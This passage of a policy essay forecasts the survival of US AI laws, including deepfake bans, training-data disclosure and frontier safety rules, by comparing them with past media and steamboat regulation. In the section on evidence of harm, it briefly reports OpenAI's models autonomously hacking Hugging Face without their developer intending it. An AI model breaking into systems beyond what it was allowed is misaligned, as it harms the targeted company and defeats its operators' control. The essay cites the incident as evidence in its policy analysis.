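The number of laws also affects how likely some protection is to survive. Suppose a federal law has a 90% chance of lasting ten years and each of three state laws has a 70% chance. If the states' fates are independent, the chance that at least one state law survives is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Because developers tend to follow one set of procedures everywhere, one surviving law in a large state might provide much of the protection of all three. But it is doubtful that the states' fates are independent, since a First Amendment ruling against California's framework duty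 would also endanger New York's and Illinois's, and an act of Congress could override all three.

Even a temporary override could be hard to reverse. Federal law normally suspends a conflicting state law without repealing it, so the states' frontier safety laws could apply again after a three-year override expired. But by then the state offices that receive incident reports might have lost their staff, and companies would have pressed Congress to extend the override. Britain's 1955 Act on horror comics was also temporary at first, and it is still law.

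## Does the media record predict the fate of AI safety rules?

Since 2001 American courts have blocked nine laws on violent video games and ruled against election-deepfake laws in three states. Opponents of AI regulation can build a short argument on that record:

1. Early restrictions on new media in the United States mostly failed.
2. They failed because they targeted content, used vague terms and lacked proof of harm.
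3. AI safety rules share those features.
4. So AI safety rules will be short-lived.

The media record does not support a single prediction for all AI safety rules, because they differ from one another much more than the laws on comics and games did. The record is also more mixed than it looks.

### How many early restrictions failed

The table covers 23 American rules. Each lifespan runs from the year the rule began until a court first blocked it or its makers ended it.

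| Rules | Number | Lasted 32 years or more | Ended by a court | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State film boards, including Pennsylvania's second | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Los Angeles County's comics ordinance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marshfield's arcade ban | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Violent-game laws | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Broadcast licensing, equal time, the indecency ban, and the Mayflower and fairness doctrines | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
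| Total | 23 | 11 | 16 | 3 |

Twenty of the 23 rules have ended, so most failed in that sense, but eleven of the 23 lasted at least 32 years. The other twelve lasted eleven years or less, and nine of those were versions of the same law on violent games. If those nine count as one case, eleven of the fifteen cases lasted at least 32 years.

The table leaves out most local ordinances, which tended to fall out of use without a lawsuit. Adding them would raise the share of rules that ended but lower the share that courts ended.

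### Why they ended

Only ten of the twenty endings, those of the nine game laws and the comics ordinance, clearly fit the explanation that rules ended because they targeted content, were vague and lacked proof of harm. Courts ended six film boards mainly because the boards imposed prior restraints with poor safeguards. No court ended the other four rules. Maryland's legislature let its board lapse, Marshfield's voters lifted their ban, and the FCC replaced one doctrine and later abandoned the other.

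The ban on indecent broadcasts has all three supposedly fatal features and is 99 years old. State film boards had them too, for decades before 1952. These features seem to make a rule fragile only once judges treat the medium as speech and someone with money is willing to sue. Broadcasters had the money to sue, but they risked losing their licences.

Industry codes ended few laws directly, but they helped in court. In *Brown*, the game industry's ratings weakened California's defense of its law. AI companies could similarly argue that their voluntary safety frameworks make a law unnecessary. That argument would be weaker against California's SB 53, which requires companies to publish and follow such frameworks, so the frameworks are no longer an alternative to the law.

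Some AI rules have also failed for reasons the argument doesn't cover. For example, a court relied on Section 230 to reject California's requirement that platforms remove reported election deepfakes within 72 hours (Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*).

### Which AI rules share the fatal features

Bans on election deepfakes closely resemble the game laws. Hawaii's 2024 law covered advertising that created a risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). All campaign advertising is meant to change votes, so a speaker had to guess which deceptive-looking adverts an official would consider harmful. The judge who struck down the law found that it discriminated by content and by speaker (The Washington Times,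 2026). California's similar law against posting election deepfakes had already failed strict scrutiny in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

Montana's and Minnesota's laws have had different fates, and the difference has little to do with their wording. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred Montana's officials from enforcing its law against Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and the political committee whose advertising he coordinates. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that she thought their fear of enforcement was reasonable because of complaints and official action during the primaries. *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) reports that the law required disclosures on deepfakes, so courts can block enforcement of labelling rules too when they apply to political speech.

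Minnesota has kept its 2023 ban on election deepfakes so far. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block it because the challenger, a state legislator, had waited sixteen months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). The state wants a separate challenge by X dismissed, arguing that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). If that argument succeeds, the law will be safer because it is little used, much like Britain's 1955 Act on horror comics.

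Minnesota's separate ban on "nudification" tools has better prospects, although the Justice Department sided with Musk against it (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law banning* (2026)).

Disclosure laws only partly share these features. A law requiring disclosure of training data doesn't stop anyone from publishing, and under the easier tests for commercial disclosures the state doesn't have to prove that undisclosed data cause harm. Popular AI notes that under California's AB 2013, an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used her drawings may learn the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, which makes it less useful to her and cheaper for developers to obey.

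Of the AI rules, frontier safety laws have the least in common with early media rules. They do not ban any model or any answer a model gives, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage. Their weakest part is probably the duty to summarise risk assessments.

A state can also make its own AI rules harder to defend. According to R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, Montana's "right to compute" law presumes that rules affecting AI and computing should be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That standard is close to strict scrutiny, and it could apply to rules that have nothing to do with speech.

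### Whether the fear of AI is a moral panic

In 1972 the sociologist Stanley Cohen described a moral panic as a rapid rise in concern about a person, group or thing that seems to threaten a society's values. Editors, politicians and religious leaders present the threat in a stereotyped form and propose remedies. Later the concern disappears or drops from view.

Technology panics have a further cause, according to the psychologist Amy Orben. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a cycle with four stages:

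1. A new technology alarms the public, especially on behalf of children.
2. Politicians gain from the alarm but leave scientists to find the answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat each technology as unlike the ones before it.
4. The research comes too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology starts the cycle again.

Orben's leading example is Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be glad to have their children listen to a radio play instead of using their phones.

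The cycle helps explain why states that restrict new media so often lack proof of harm. Legislators act when public alarm is high, and the studies that might support the restrictions come years later.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, uses the same history to argue against new statutes. He traces a pattern of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. In 1899, for instance, a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". Dickinson thinks that the general law of negligence, fraud and defamation can handle most new harms. When ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, defamation law already covered false and damaging statements. General rules also stay useful as technology changes because they name no technology. Dickinson accepts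 that new technology sometimes requires new law, but thinks that judges usually only need to clarify how existing law applies.

People often panic about new technologies, but that does not show they are wrong about AI. Suppose one new technology in ten is seriously dangerous, and people panic about nine in ten technologies, dangerous or harmless. Among 100 technologies, nine of the ten dangerous ones and 81 of the 90 harmless ones cause a panic. Nine of the 90 technologies that cause a panic are therefore dangerous, which is still one in ten. When people are equally likely to panic about dangerous and harmless technologies, a panic is not evidence either way.

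Orben criticizes the cycle for delaying the policies needed to make sure technologies benefit society, and she does not use it to dismiss such fears either.

Examples of past panics also tend to come from technologies that proved fairly harmless. Dickinson's elevator example is more mixed than he suggests. Some early elevator laws were silly. Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. But other laws required safety clutches and automatic doors, and people had good reason to fear a falling elevator.

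Even if the panic account is right about the fear, it also explains little about how long laws last. If Freitas-Groff is right that policies persist because attention fades, a law that began in a panic may last longer once people calm down.

R Street, a free-market think tank, offers better evidence that AI laws in particular may be short-lived. It describes "buyer's remorse" among politicians who passed AI laws in a hurry, with Colorado as its main example. It also notes that Governor Newsom asked California's legislature to fix a law on labelling AI content before the law took effect, because he feared for users' privacy. It objects to the frontier safety laws for a different reason. It thinks federal officials should handle risks such as biological weapons because they have more information and security clearances. So although it writes of "AI panic", it does not treat those risks as imaginary.

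### Media laws or boiler laws

The choice of which earlier technologies to compare with AI is important when forecasting the fate of its safety rules. Some forecasters begin with comics and games, but *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, starts with commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. Forecasters could also use laws on steamboats, food and medicines, whose history looks very different from that of rules on comics and games.

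In April 1838 the four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people were killed or went missing. Congress passed a safety law that year that required inspectors to check that boilers were safe, but it didn't define "safe" and it left local judges to choose the inspectors. After the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson in July 1852, Congress took 33 days to pass a stricter law with pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement stayed weak. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 or more people. In 1871 Congress set up a national inspection service, and the Coast Guard still does its work.

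Congress rewrote the steamboat law twice in 33 years, a hazard rate of about 6% a year for the text, but steamboat inspection has continued for 188 years. Like the media laws, the first steamboat law was hasty and vague, and Congress responded by making it more precise. It did so partly because each explosion reminded people why the law was needed, and partly because regulating boilers did not restrict speech, so steamboat owners had no First Amendment case against the inspectors.

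Business support also helped. The largest meatpackers at first opposed federal inspection in 1906, then backed it on condition that taxpayers paid for it. They wanted to win back customers after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in their plants. The largest AI developers may have a similar commercial reason to accept frontier safety laws.

Bad physical-safety laws can also last a long time. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing twelve tons or more, but the law also covered the light motor cars of the 1890s. Parliament took 31 years to drop the flag requirement and raise the limit.

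In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024), Ruth Appel, then a researcher at Stanford, compares the two technologies feature by feature and concludes that, for regulatory purposes, they differ mostly in degree. Both personalise what users see, are opaque, and require decisions about what content to allow. But her paper is about content moderation, and she acknowledges that generative AI has many other uses and that some people think it could be far more destructive.

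The best comparison depends on the rule more than on the technology. The media cases fit rules about what an AI system might persuade people to believe, but boiler regulation is a better comparison for rules about what a system might do to a power station. A single law can contain both kinds of rule, which is a reason for drafters to keep them separate. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* warns that disputes over content would probably break up any bipartisan agreement on AI.

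The same article recommends aviation as a model for reporting incidents. American airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which circulates them anonymously, so companies worry less about lawsuits and bad publicity. By contrast, many businesses joined a federal scheme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. California's frontier law makes incident reports compulsory, which avoids that problem but gives companies a reason to define incidents narrowly.

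### What evidence of harm AI offers

The evidence against comics and games was about how stories affect children's minds, and better studies would have had to follow children for years.

Testers can measure some dangerous AI abilities directly. For example, they can see whether a model breaks into a protected computer network, then repeat the test with the next model. There has also been at least one real incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face autonomously and without OpenAI intending it. Members of Congress from both parties cited this recent case in 2026 when they introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

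The Hugging Face case is good evidence that models can break into a company without anyone telling them to, but much weaker evidence that a model will kill 50 people. A state defending a frontier law would still be arguing from a forecast. Unlike California in *Brown*, though, it could point to a measured ability and a real break-in, neither of which depends on how a story affects its readers.

The evidence on companion chatbots is closer to the evidence on comics. Individual cases such as the death of Megan Garcia's son are terrible, and a court can read what the chatbot wrote, which is more reliable than Wertham's altered accounts. But individual cases cannot show how often chatbots harm or help children. Researchers need comparison groups to measure that.

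Election-deepfake laws seem to have the least evidence behind them. Hawaii's statute required only a risk of harm to a candidate. Minnesota's case lost credibility when the judge agreed that AI-generated material cast doubt on an entire declaration, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison*, an account by the challengers' lawyers.

### Rules that lapse without repeal

A rule can stop working even if it stays in force unchanged. South Korea's shutdown law, for example, restricted computer games while teenagers moved to their phones. AI rules are more exposed to this than most because many rely on technical thresholds.

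SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, or about 28% a year. The cost would have dropped below $100 million within about a year and a half, and from then on the cost test would have decided which models the law covered. By 2029, $100 million would buy more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the effective threshold would have tripled without any change to the law.

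SB 53 dropped the cost test, so the law covers more models, not fewer, as computing gets cheaper. It could still fail to cover a dangerous model if better training methods produce one with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones that bill covered.

Laws on chatbots may become outdated even faster. R Street points out that many states wrote them with text conversations in mind, and that mandatory notices could interrupt people who use AI for hearing or cognitive assistance.

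An agency could keep a threshold up to date, but Dickinson argues that American rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it and issue informal guidance instead. Guidance is easier to change and therefore easier to abandon, as when the FCC reversed its position on talk shows.

### Three worked forecasts

The numbers in these forecasts illustrate how much each assumption matters and are not estimates of what will happen.

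The choice of reference class alone can produce almost any answer:

| Reference class | Hazard rate | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state laws | 0.22% a year | 99% |
| Industry codes | 1.4% a year | 93% |
| Steamboat statutes, counting each rewrite as an end | 6% a year | 73% |
| State film boards after 1952 | 7.6% a year | 67% |
| AI statutes so far | 11% a year | 56% |
| Violent-game laws | 50% a year or more | 3% or less |

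The rate at which AI statutes end comes from six laws: Colorado's first act, the EU AI Act, California's training-data law, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. They have been on the books for about nine years combined, and only Colorado's has ended. This is so little data that one more ending would double the rate.

A more useful forecast separates the risk from courts from the risk from politicians. Let *s* be the chance that someone brings a timely challenge and gets a ruling within five years, *w* the chance that the ruling ends the law, and *h* the yearly risk that a legislature, Congress or an agency ends it. Then

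five-year survival = (1 − *s* × *w*) × (1 − *h*)⁵

A reasonable starting point for *h* is 4% a year, roughly the geometric mean of the 11% for AI statutes and the 1.5% suggested earlier for an ordinary law in its first decade.

Politicians are unlikely to repeal a state ban on election deepfakes, because it is popular and few businesses lose money by it, so *h* can fall to 2%. The courts are a much greater threat. Judges who reached the First Amendment question in California, Hawaii and Montana all favoured the challengers, which suggests setting *w* at 0.9. National litigants such as X are willing to sue, but a challenge can come too late, as in Minnesota, so *s* might be 0.85. The ban's chance of surviving five years is then (1 − 0.9 × 0.85) × 0.98⁵, or about 21%.

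That forecast depends most on the assumption that somebody sues. If a challenge were certain, the law's chance of survival would fall to 9%. If officials in a state never enforced the law and the chance of a challenge, *s*, was only 0.4, the law's chance of survival would be 58%. If other judges followed Montana's and protected only the people who sued, a ban could also remain law but have little effect on the campaigns that mattered.

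For California's training-data law, *s* is 1 because xAI has already sued. Judge Bernal's doubts favour xAI and the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling probably favours the state, so *w* might be 0.3. The law costs companies little, but Congress could suspend it. The June draft would have suspended state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Raising *h* slightly to 5% gives a 54% chance of survival. That chance is 70% if *w* is 0.1 and 31% if *w* is 0.6.

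A frontier safety law such as SB 53 has fewer likely challengers, because it costs the leading developers little. But xAI has sued over a milder duty, so *s* might be 0.4. A judge could strike down the requirement for summaries of risk assessments and leave the rest of the law in place, so *w* stays at about 0.3. Congress is the main threat, and its repeated attempts to override state laws justify raising *h* to 7%. These values give the law a 61% chance of survival.

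| Law | Central case | If things go well for the law | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election-deepfake ban | 21% | 58% (few challengers) | 9% (certain challenge) |
| Training-data disclosure | 54% | 70% (xAI's case is weak) | 31% (xAI's case is strong) |
| Frontier safety law | 61% | 80% (*h* falls to 2%) | 39% (*h* rises to 15%) |

A federal floor would justify the 2% rate for frontier laws. At 15% a year, the chance of a federal override within five years is slightly better than even. The November election made a federal floor more likely, but a later Congress could change the odds again.

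In the forecasts, a law survives if some version of it remains. A stricter definition would shorten several lifespans. The text of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 lasted about three months, until the agreed amendment became law in March (IAPP's *The new frontier*).

A law can also stay in force after it stops having an effect. If there were a 70% chance that the 10²⁶ threshold will still catch the most dangerous models in five years, the chance that California's law is both in force and still covering them would be about 43%, compared with a 61% chance that it is in force.
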